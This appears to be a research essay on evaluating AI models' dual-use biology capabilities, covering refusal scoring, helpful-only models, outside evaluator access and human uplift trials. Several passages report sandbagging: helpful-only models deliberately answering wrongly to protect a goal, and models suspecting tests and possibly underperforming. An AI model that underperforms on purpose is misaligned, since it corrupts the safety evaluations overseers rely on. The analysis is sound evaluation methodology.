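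In the 2025 workshop version of *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, three of six models refused every task. In the 2026 paper, seven of 15 did, four of them Claude models and three from the GPT-5 family. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model that never refused, was one of the two best performers. Counting refusals as zero would have made Sonnet 4 and all four open-weight models in the study appear far more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which refused every task.

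Cai and colleagues avoid this by leaving refusals out of the average scores and reporting refusal rates separately. However, they seem to count refusals as failures when calculating success rates. On the task of choosing a design tool, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B refused four of ten runs and has a perfect average score of 1.00 but a success rate of 0.6.

GPT-OSS 120B refused in 20% to 70% of its runs on four of the eight tasks, and never on the other four. If those refusals were independent, about 4% of complete projects would contain no refusals. Gemini 3 Pro never refused, so its failures are better evidence about ability. It succeeded in every run on four tasks, but in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of runs on the others. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the eight success rates to estimate success on the whole project, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

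### Telling a refusal from inability

When a model gives no answer, the evaluator has to work out why. The clearest case is when an outside filter blocks the request, because the model never attempted the task. SecureBio records these blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

If the model does reply, the evaluator can look at the reason given. Weidener and colleagues use one code for replies that cite inability and others for replies that cite safety policy or possible misuse. However, "I can't help with that" could mean either inability or refusal, and even a clearly stated reason may be wrong. For example, a model trained to avoid a subject might reply that it lacks knowledge of it.

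A better check is to set a harmless task that needs the same skill, as RefusalBench does with its matched prompts. A model that completes the benign version and declines only the dual-use one probably has the skill. Cai and colleagues recommend harmless substitutes where possible, mainly because they are safer to work with. But a substitute can't test pathogen-specific knowledge. Developers can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data, and a model trained that way might do the harmless task well but be unable to do the dual-use one.

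Agents sometimes stop for no apparent reason. When Cai and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 to generate new versions of the protein, it stopped early in seven of ten runs and averaged 0.29. Without those seven runs, its average was 0.97, above the human experts' 0.86. The formula for refusals also fits here, since 0.3 × 0.97 is 0.29. The higher average comes from only three runs, so it is weak evidence that the model is better than an expert. Counting early stops as failures makes sense if the agent has to work unattended, but a person supervising it could restart it.

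Hedged partial answers are harder to classify, because a model can announce a refusal and then help anyway. GPT-5.5 did this repeatedly when SecureBio ran it on ABLE. It included a refusal statement in every run of the planning task, but in many runs it went on to research an "alternative" plan that met many of the original criteria. When asked to choose a design tool, it sometimes declined and then named several correct ones. On one task in another SecureBio benchmark for agents, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

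The simple formula doesn't hold for these answers, because it assumes that a refusal scores zero. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude every run with a refusal statement, which left no runs for the planning task. Its raw scores include whatever the model produced, and on several tasks the raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. The raw score is more useful here because it measures how much help the user received and sets a minimum for the model's ability. The best practice is to grade the content of every reply and record separately whether it included a refusal. RefusalBench partly does this with its category for partial compliance.

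Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest case to detect. A sandbagging model answers the question but does worse than it could, perhaps because it has recognised a test. The evaluator sees no refusals, so *r* is 0 and the range shrinks to a single number that is too low. The pattern of errors sometimes reveals sandbagging. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would get about 25 right, so a model that got only 10 would almost certainly have known many of the answers and avoided them. This check would miss a model that aimed for a mediocre score.

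Evaluators can also look for an unexplained drop in scores between harmless and hazardous questions of similar difficulty, or read the model's reasoning where the company makes it available. Neither method is conclusive, because hazardous questions may be harder in ways the evaluator hasn't noticed, and the model may leave its motive out of the written reasoning. A company can create the same problem by weakening answers without telling the user, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5's help on AI development. Testing a helpful-only model removes most ordinary refusals, but the model may still not be trying its best.

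### Refusal and ability in 32 models

An answer, like a refusal, is poor evidence of whether a model has an ability. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, August 2026) tested 32 models with 631 prompts asking for the sequence of a toxin-like protein, and used specialised software to check whether the answers were plausible or gibberish.

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal Rate | Share of the 631 prompts that the model declined |
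| Valid Rate | Share of the 631 prompts for which the model gave a sequence of acceptable length |
| Toxicity Rate | Share of the extracted sequences that a program predicted to be toxic |
| Functional Harmfulness Rate (FHR) | Share of the 631 prompts for which the model complied and its sequence had an acceptable length, resembled natural toxins and was predicted to be toxic |

Refusal Rate was almost unrelated to FHR across the 32 models (a rank correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship). The ten models that refused nothing had FHRs ranging from 0% to 24.4%.

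FHR counts refusals as failures, so it measures what a user got from the model. The formula at the start of this section gives the range in which each model's FHR would have fallen if the model had attempted every prompt. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refusal Rate | FHR | Possible FHR with no refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% to 57.4% |
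| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 24.1% to 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% to 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% to 100% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same FHR, but GPT-5.2 refused over 40% of the prompts. Among the prompts it answered, about 42% of its sequences passed every check, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B also have the same FHR as each other, but Qwen attempted every prompt and nearly always failed, while GPT-5 attempted so few that its score is almost no guide to its ability.

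Quan and colleagues divide the models into three groups. Five refused more than 90% of the prompts and had an FHR of at most 1.1%. Nine refused less but still had an FHR below 5%, because they were bad at producing plausible proteins. The other 18 had an FHR of 5% or more. Refusal Rate identifies the first group but can't separate the nine incapable models from the 18 capable ones, since most models in both of those groups refused very little.

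Among the 27 models outside the first group, those that refused more tended to have a higher FHR (a correlation of 0.47). Quan and colleagues think this is because more capable models refuse more often but also produce better sequences when they comply. Among models that refused less than 10% of the prompts, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance.

Valid Rate, used as the measure of biological ability, correlates strongly with FHR (0.82), partly because a sequence has to be valid to count towards FHR. But models with similar Valid Rates can have very different FHRs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a Valid Rate of 79.4% and an FHR of 11.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash had 69.3% and 50.7%. Refusals also lower Valid Rate, so it can't measure the ability of a model that refuses nearly everything.

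All of these results are computer predictions, and nobody made or tested the proteins. In a control test, the toxicity program labelled 57% of random sequences toxic. The checks for resemblance to natural toxins removed all of those false alarms, so FHR is much more informative than Toxicity Rate. However, a high FHR still doesn't show that a model can design a working toxin.

Quan and colleagues expect the incapable group to shrink as models improve. A later version of a model in that group could start producing plausible toxins while refusing as often as before, and an evaluator who tracked only refusals would miss the change.

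## Testing a model with its safeguards off

A company can avoid most of these problems for evaluators by removing the refusals before testing. It can switch off the safety classifiers and test the weights it sells, or test a helpful-only model, which has different weights. Anthropic did both with Mythos 5, so two biology scores in the same system card can come from different models.

### What each method removes

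Switching off a model's classifiers stops them from blocking answers or triggering a fallback, but it doesn't undo any training the model has had to refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio this kind of access to GPT-5.5, and the model still refused 4.9% of the questions on one test. Because it might have answered some or all of those questions correctly, its true score could lie anywhere in a range of about five percentage points, which is narrow enough for most purposes.

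Specialists who test a model for dangerous help have to make requests that are openly about weapons, which the model is more likely to decline, so they need a helpful-only model. A developer can make one by teaching an early version of the model to follow instructions without the examples that teach it to decline, or by training a finished model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Companies also use helpful-only models outside biology. For example, Anthropic included one when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign by itself.

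Neither method restores knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data or corrects faults in the test itself. While preparing the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic found that some software tools had failed during its earlier tests of Opus 4.8, and it published revised scores. The scores changed very little, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 without knowing about the errors.

### The tests of Mythos 5

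Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5, without classifiers, for the tests on designing new biological sequences, because refusals were unlikely to lower those scores.

| Test | Version | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | Helpful-only | 0.77 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
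| Long virology task 2 | Helpful-only | 0.91 | Same |
| Virology questions with images | Helpful-only | 0.56 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | Helpful-only | Viable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens | Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all 10 |
| RNA design | Final | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | 57 specialists |
| RNA prediction | Final | Above the 90th percentile | The same 57 specialists |
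| Predicting whether a virus shell will assemble | Final | Better than a standard protein language model | No human score |

On the first virology task, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than two older models, Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks, and doesn't think the model is less capable. That is plausible, but a model that was deliberately holding back would also leave out steps, and Anthropic had noticed the helpful-only version considering refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

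The RNA tests are better evidence, because the model had no obvious reason to refuse and could not have memorised the answers. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, supplied unpublished RNA sequences with a score for each, without revealing what the score measured. The task was to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The human participants were 57 people Dyno had recruited from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and they had two or three hours. Mythos 5 had eight attempts, and in one it designed a better sequence than any of the people did.

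Dyno also supplied the virus-shell test. In one version, the models could train on potentially misleading data from a different type of the virus. Several older Claude models did worse with these data than by reasoning alone, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

The strongest sign of dangerous ability came from a defensive exercise. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, planned how to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist pairs. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

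Anthropic takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair used the model, so the exercise didn't measure how large that advantage would have been without it. With only six pairs, a couple of unusually good generalists or language-model experts could have produced the same ranking.

Specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model were impressed by its speed and command of the literature. Two of the biologists rated it at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. They also found invented citations, overcomplicated designs and occasional errors that would have ruined an experiment if uncaught. The protocols stayed superficial until an expert improved them.

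In chemistry, Anthropic relied on human judgement and reported no automated test with an expert baseline. Its expert testers rated the model's help at or near specialist level, slightly above the typical rating in biology. The model was good at weighing several properties of a compound at once and at following established procedures, but it made arithmetic errors and could not reliably write or check the standard notation for molecules. It also presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, so a user could tell them apart only by recalculating everything. This would hinder a novice much more than a trained chemist.

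### How Anthropic reached its verdict

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached its first threshold, which concerns known weapons. This was the default conclusion unless the tests produced compelling evidence to the contrary. If the helpful-only model held back a little on the virology tasks, that did not change the conclusion.

A low score could matter much more for the second threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The evidence that it had crossed the threshold included the rice exercise, the virus-shell test and reports from several specialists that the model had done work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do.

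The model's two most important weaknesses were that it rarely had ideas reviewers considered new and that its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept the user's framing, and it carried out plans despite detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also assumes that AI systems usually do less well in real work than on tests with clear scoring, and it notes that getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise.

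Nobody had made the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not tell whether they would work. The graders might have been impressed by designs that would fail or doubted some that would succeed.

### Opus 5.5 and the later Mythos models

Anthropic's tests for novel weapons have changed more slowly than its models. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the newest automated test for this threshold was the RNA task, which Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The group wants Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organisations and run larger exercises with human participants.

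To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again gave people 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific project. One scenario concerned bacteriophages and the other rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model; the corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model.

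These results show a clear gain in speed but a much weaker gain in quality. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Participants never tried the work without the model, so their judgments of what they could have done without it are not very reliable. Some of the difficulties they reported came from the software around the model, so a better interface might have improved the results.

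The 15 days saved with Mythos 5.2 and the 72.5 days saved with Mythos 5 can't be compared because the tasks were different, so the gap isn't evidence that the newer model saves less time. The quoted results also refer to the model only as "Claude Mythos 5.2", so it is unclear whether participants used a helpful-only version or the one that customers get.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold either. thezvi agrees but says Anthropic should explain what result would have changed its mind, which seems fair. If Anthropic specified a feasibility score in advance, for instance, outsiders could see how close each new model came to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report, so two verdicts of "not crossed" may refer to different standards.

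### Grok and the missing details

It is harder to tell what xAI tested. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper and faster relative of Grok 4, xAI writes that it removed safeguards for its tests of dual-use ability, but it doesn't specify which ones. It could have switched off the system prompt and the filters without changing the model, but removing the refusal training would have required different weights.

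xAI ran all its evaluations on a version close to the final release, so the refusal training was probably still there. If so, Grok may have declined some of the questions. The card gives no refusal rate for these tests, so a reader can't calculate the range in which the true scores lie.

| Test | Grok 4 Fast |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding of biological laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 39.0% |
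| Practical virology, text questions only (VCT) | 54.5% |
| Weapons-related knowledge, biology (WMDP) | 85.2% |
| Weapons-related knowledge, chemistry (WMDP) | 77.5% |

xAI left out the virology questions with images, so the virology score isn't directly comparable with the nearly identical 56% for Mythos 5, a much newer and larger model. xAI also gives no human scores, which makes it hard to know whether 39.0% on laboratory protocols is alarming. It cautions that a high score shows greater ability to support weapons development, but not necessarily greater risk.

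One extra table could fix most of this. For each test, it would list the model version, the safeguards that were off, the share of questions refused and the human score on the same questions.

### How a helpful-only model can mislead

Training a model never to refuse can change its other behavior. Researchers found several such changes in helpful-only versions of three Claude models and of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

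Some of the models still refused. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user later asked about it. Evaluators therefore still have to record refusals separately, as they would with an ordinary model.

The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 was also more likely to underperform on purpose. In one test, the researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal the models had been given. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and disregarded that information. The helpful-only version deliberately gave wrong answers much more often to protect the goal. The other helpful-only models did this no more than their ordinary counterparts, so helpful-only training doesn't always produce this behaviour.

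Most of the helpful-only models also went along with users who expressed delusions. Apparently, a model that learns never to refuse a request may also learn not to question anything else. This could affect the verdict on Mythos 5, because the specialists who found that it noticed flaws in a plan but carried it out anyway were mostly using the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic counted this lack of resistance as one of the two main reasons the model fell short of the second threshold, but it may partly be a side effect of the training that removed refusals.

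If so, the Mythos 5 that vetted customers use might challenge bad plans more often and give better scientific advice than the tests suggested. Some evidence counts against this explanation. Mythos 5.2 also showed poor judgement, although it may have been a helpful-only version too. The other main weakness, a lack of original ideas, also appeared in the rice exercise, where the pairs used the final Mythos 5.

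To test whether the compliance training itself caused the problems, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of smaller Claude and Qwen models. Models trained on examples of complying with harmful requests developed many of the same faults. Some began to express troubling wishes, such as for greater capabilities. When the researchers replaced those examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models still refused harmful requests and showed no comparable change in character.

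Better training reduced most of the faults. The researchers wrote a description of a model that consistently helps with everything and trained the models on questions about it. These models showed less regret about their answers and were less likely to express alarming aims. But they still often endorsed delusions, and those also trained on invented documents based on the description underperformed on purpose more often. An evaluator might therefore get a model with a steadier character but less trustworthy scores.

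All of these findings are about behaviour, and they don't show that a helpful-only model knows less biology than the version on sale. Anthropic could compare the two versions of Mythos 5 with little effort by giving both the RNA task, which neither has much reason to refuse. If the scores differed greatly, readers would have reason not to apply the helpful-only results to the product.

The helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 also came from earlier in training, but an earlier snapshot isn't always weaker. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released, as thezvi notes. METR's test could therefore have overstated the abilities of the model customers received.

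Neither method stops newer models from suspecting that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test could score misleadingly low even with every safeguard switched off.

### What outside evaluators receive

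Anthropic runs most evaluations itself but also gives outside groups versions of the model with refusal training, without it, or both. The groups do very different jobs, and some don't need to use the model.

| Outside group | Model | Task | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | Mythos 5 | Specialists looked for dangerous help in biology | Mostly the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Frontier Design | Mythos 5 | Rice exercise | Final Mythos 5 |
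| Dyno Therapeutics | Mythos 5 | Supplied unpublished sequences and graded the answers | Anthropic ran the model |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | Biology tests | Two checkpoints with the biology filter off |
| METR | Mythos 5.2 | AI research ability | Early version |

Government institutes test models as well. Anthropic described its work with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 as voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the September release was the first time Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. The institute did test the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release two months later.

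Time is another constraint. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones around a model's particular strengths. thezvi infers from METR's report on Mythos 5.2 that METR could run few tests and had to rely on near-anecdotal evidence. Good elicitation takes repeated attempts, so an outside group with a week may report a lower score than the company's own staff could get.

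The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for more regular access. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it calls for testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

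The Code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. It gives a helpful-only model as an example of the latter. Companies can provide access through an API or on their own premises, so they need not hand over the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

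### How widely to share an unrestricted model

The best argument for wider access is that companies assess their own models. If a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to restrict a product it wants to sell. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 was a close call based on mixed evidence, and another group with the same model might reasonably have disagreed. MCNAIR recommends independent assessments of the risk itself, which would go further than having outsiders run a few of the tests.

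Outside evaluators can also make results comparable. One institute with access to Mythos, Grok and GPT models could give them all the same questions, with the same safeguards off and the same rule for scoring refusals. The companies have little reason to do this for each other. At present, readers have to compare a score from a virology test that includes images with a score from one that doesn't.

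The security argument is that a weapons programme would want an unrestricted version of the strongest model, and each additional organisation with access gives attackers more staff to bribe and more accounts to break into. The tests also produce dangerous material. Specialists spend days getting a model to plan biological attacks, and the transcripts would be valuable to an attacker even if the model stayed secure. In 2025 Anthropic defended giving trusted parties a version without safeguards, but only "in limited cases", saying this was necessary to measure a model's full ability.

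This is a strong objection to giving dozens of university groups a helpful-only model, but a much weaker reason to give an established institute eight days instead of two months, because a longer test by the same people on the same secure system adds relatively little risk. Companies could therefore improve outside testing a good deal by giving more time to the few groups they already trust.

Dyno's tests suggest a way to involve other groups. Anthropic kept control of the model, and Dyno kept the correct answers until it had graded the results. A small laboratory could contribute an unpublished problem in the same way, without handling an unrestricted model. The laboratory would still have to trust the company to run the right version and report every attempt, whereas an institute with direct access could check both.

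## Human trials and the version the participants used

A model can do well on a virology test and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them to groups at random, so that differences in talent and experience tend to even out. One group works on a task with only the internet, and another has the internet and a model. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

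Researchers also have to decide which version of the model to give participants. Three biology trials each made a different choice, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Measuring uplift

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed with only the internet, and *p*₂ the share who succeed with a model as well. Researchers can state uplift as a ratio, *p*₂ / *p*₁, or as a difference, *p*₂ − *p*₁. With invented numbers:

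| Task | Internet only | With a model | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5 percentage points |
| Easy | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 5 percentage points |

On both tasks the model helps five more people per hundred succeed, but the ratio of success rates makes the model look far more powerful on the hard task. The difference in success rates is more useful for estimating how many extra people could do something dangerous. The ratio is also unstable when successes are rare. If each group had 100 people and two more of the internet group had managed the hard task, the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.4.

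Some trials instead grade the quality of a written plan and compare average marks as a ratio. A plan with twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

The word "uplift" implies that the model helps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because the evidence doesn't always show an improvement, as in the largest laboratory trial so far.

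### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to using language models.

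The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 participants with access to models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 and a difference of −1.4 percentage points. Because there were only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

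The models seem to have helped more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

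The researchers combined the trial's results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with AI, although the estimated probability of a benefit was about 85%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

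The participants used AI models with no safety classifiers switched on. The models were otherwise the companies' current releases, so they presumably kept their refusal training, which would put them between the public version and a helpful-only model.

For these tasks, the version the participants used was probably close to what the public could use in 2025, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow class of content then and the virus was harmless. The same trial with Fable 5 at its launch would have been very different, because its classifier covered all of virology and would have sent many of the participants' questions to a weaker model.

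### A computer trial with the safeguards on

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect in work done at a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven had technical backgrounds and worked either with or without models, usually on a single task. The other ten, from fields such as English and film, alternated between the two conditions, so the assignment was only partly random.

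Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give (2.63 to 6.87) is for a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

On the test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average of about 22%. The exception was a long virology design task, on which the internet-only group did slightly better (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers suspect this was because they gave everyone the most important paper, which left less for the models to add.

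Participants used commercial models with their ordinary safeguards, through a tool that the researchers provided. Of the three trials, this one came closest to testing the public version. At least some of the safeguards were active, because two of four models refused most or all of the prompts when the researchers gave them the long virology task with no human involved. But a participant who met a refusal could try another company's model.

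The paper's summary reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The researchers used a language model to check the notes participants wrote after each task for complaints about refusals or safety filters, and it found none in 89.6% of cases. They had asked participants what was unhelpful or frustrating about the models, but not specifically about safeguards, so someone who got one refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it.

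The coding has other problems. The percentages are consistent with 77 cases, more than the study had participants, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once. A separate code labelled "LLM refusal" appeared in 24.7% of cases with models, but also in 22.1% of those without. People without a model couldn't have been refused by one, so this code must have picked up something else.

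Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in biology, but their results support only the narrower claim that novices got a lot of help while the safeguards were on. No group used the same models with the safeguards off, so they can't tell how much the safeguards reduced that help.

Both trials used models from about the same period, but the trial whose models had fewer safeguards found the smaller effect. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The physical work is a better explanation, since a model can tell a beginner how to keep cells free of contamination but can't do it for them.

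### Anthropic's planning trials

In Anthropic's 2025 trials of weapons planning, the group with a model used Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through two contracting firms, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. In groups this small, one or two unusually good planners could change the average noticeably. The results still contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4.

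Anthropic has since moved to exercises in which every participant has the model, such as the rice exercise for Mythos 5 and the 16-hour projects for Mythos 5.2. These suit its threshold for novel weapons better than a trial with novices would, and another positive result with novices would not change its verdict on known weapons. The disadvantage is that these exercises rely on graders' estimates rather than a comparison with people who worked without the model.

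### How the version changes the meaning of a result

| Result | Participants had the public version | Participants had the safeguards off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uplift | The safeguards may have withheld useful help, or the model may have had none to give | The model probably added little for these people on this task |
| Uplift | Members of the public could get this help at the time | The model can help, but the public may not be able to get that help |

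A trial in which novices use a company's public chatbot is a safeguard evaluation if the chatbot refuses most of their questions. Even if the company finds no uplift and announces that its model is safe, the result could change as soon as someone bypasses the classifier or the company retrains it.

A Claude subscriber in 2025 might have got most of the help that participants in Anthropic's trial got, or almost none of it, so the trial's 2.53 does not measure the advantage subscribers had.

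### Other reasons for finding no uplift

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only about 6% finished, which left the trial much too small. It would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

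The models are also old by now, and GPT-5 became available only in the fifth week. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. Current models are considerably better at biology, so wrong sequences and reagents might no longer be an obstacle in a new trial.

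Many participants used the models poorly. Some barely used them, and 40% never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models, although a picture of a struggling cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Both the participants with models and those without named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants without models had become more confident that AI would have helped them, while those with models had become less confident in its usefulness.

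The computer trial gives clearer evidence that novices used the models poorly. On a test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. An attacker who had practised for months could presumably get more out of the same model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

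### A trial that would isolate the safeguards

Adding one group to the usual design would separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. One group would have only the internet, another the internet and the public version, and another the internet and the same model with the safeguards off. Suppose that they succeed at these invented rates:

| Group | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
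| Internet only | 10% |
| Public version | 14% |
| Safeguards off | 30% |

Without safeguards, the model adds 20 percentage points (30 − 10), but the public version adds only 4 (14 − 10). The safeguards prevent the other 16 points, or 80% of the possible uplift. A trial that left out the public version would measure the 20-point uplift but not how much of it reaches ordinary users. If the trial instead left out the safeguards-off version, readers would see only the 4-point uplift and might conclude that the model has very little knowledge of the subject.

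The two model groups would need the same weights, tools and interface. If the public version falls back to a weaker model, its group would be using two models. A fourth group with only the weaker model would show whether people gained anything from the stronger one.

Choosing the task is harder because researchers use harmless substitutes for safety, as Hong and colleagues did, and a narrow classifier may ignore a harmless virus. Both model groups would then do equally well, and the safeguards would look useless even though the trial hadn't tested them. A broad classifier like Fable's might block the substitute, but that doesn't prove it would also block a carefully disguised request for something dangerous. The researchers would have to check beforehand that the safeguards respond to the substitute roughly as they would to the dangerous task it replaces.

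Trial size is also a serious obstacle. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 14% and 30%. It would need about 1,000 in each to detect the gap between 10% and 14%. That is unrealistic for laboratory work, since even 153 people took up a laboratory for eight weeks. Researchers could use fewer people if they scored how far each person got instead of counting only those who finished.

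The same design could measure how much help honest scientists, like the vaccine researcher, lose because of safeguards. The participants would be virologists doing ordinary research, and the gap between the two model groups would measure that loss.

### Has anyone run it?

No published trial seems to have compared a helpful-only version of a 2026 model with the ordinary version. The closest attempt appears to be a trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with Claude 3, which Gupta and colleagues list as having three arms. It compared a helpful-only model with the ordinary one, which Anthropic had trained to be harmless as well as helpful. The trial came too early to measure the effect of the classifiers and fallbacks that now provide much of the protection.

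Three more recent papers address related questions but don't answer this one. In a study published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, also used three groups. One group planned a simulated attack with only the internet, another had a model from the start, and the third planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one, but it doesn't compare different safeguards.

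The participants in that study were non-experts, and most needed at least one relevant college course to qualify. The graders didn't know which participants had used a model. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers confirmed a meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. They tested the model before its release and caution that the findings don't describe the version customers would get.

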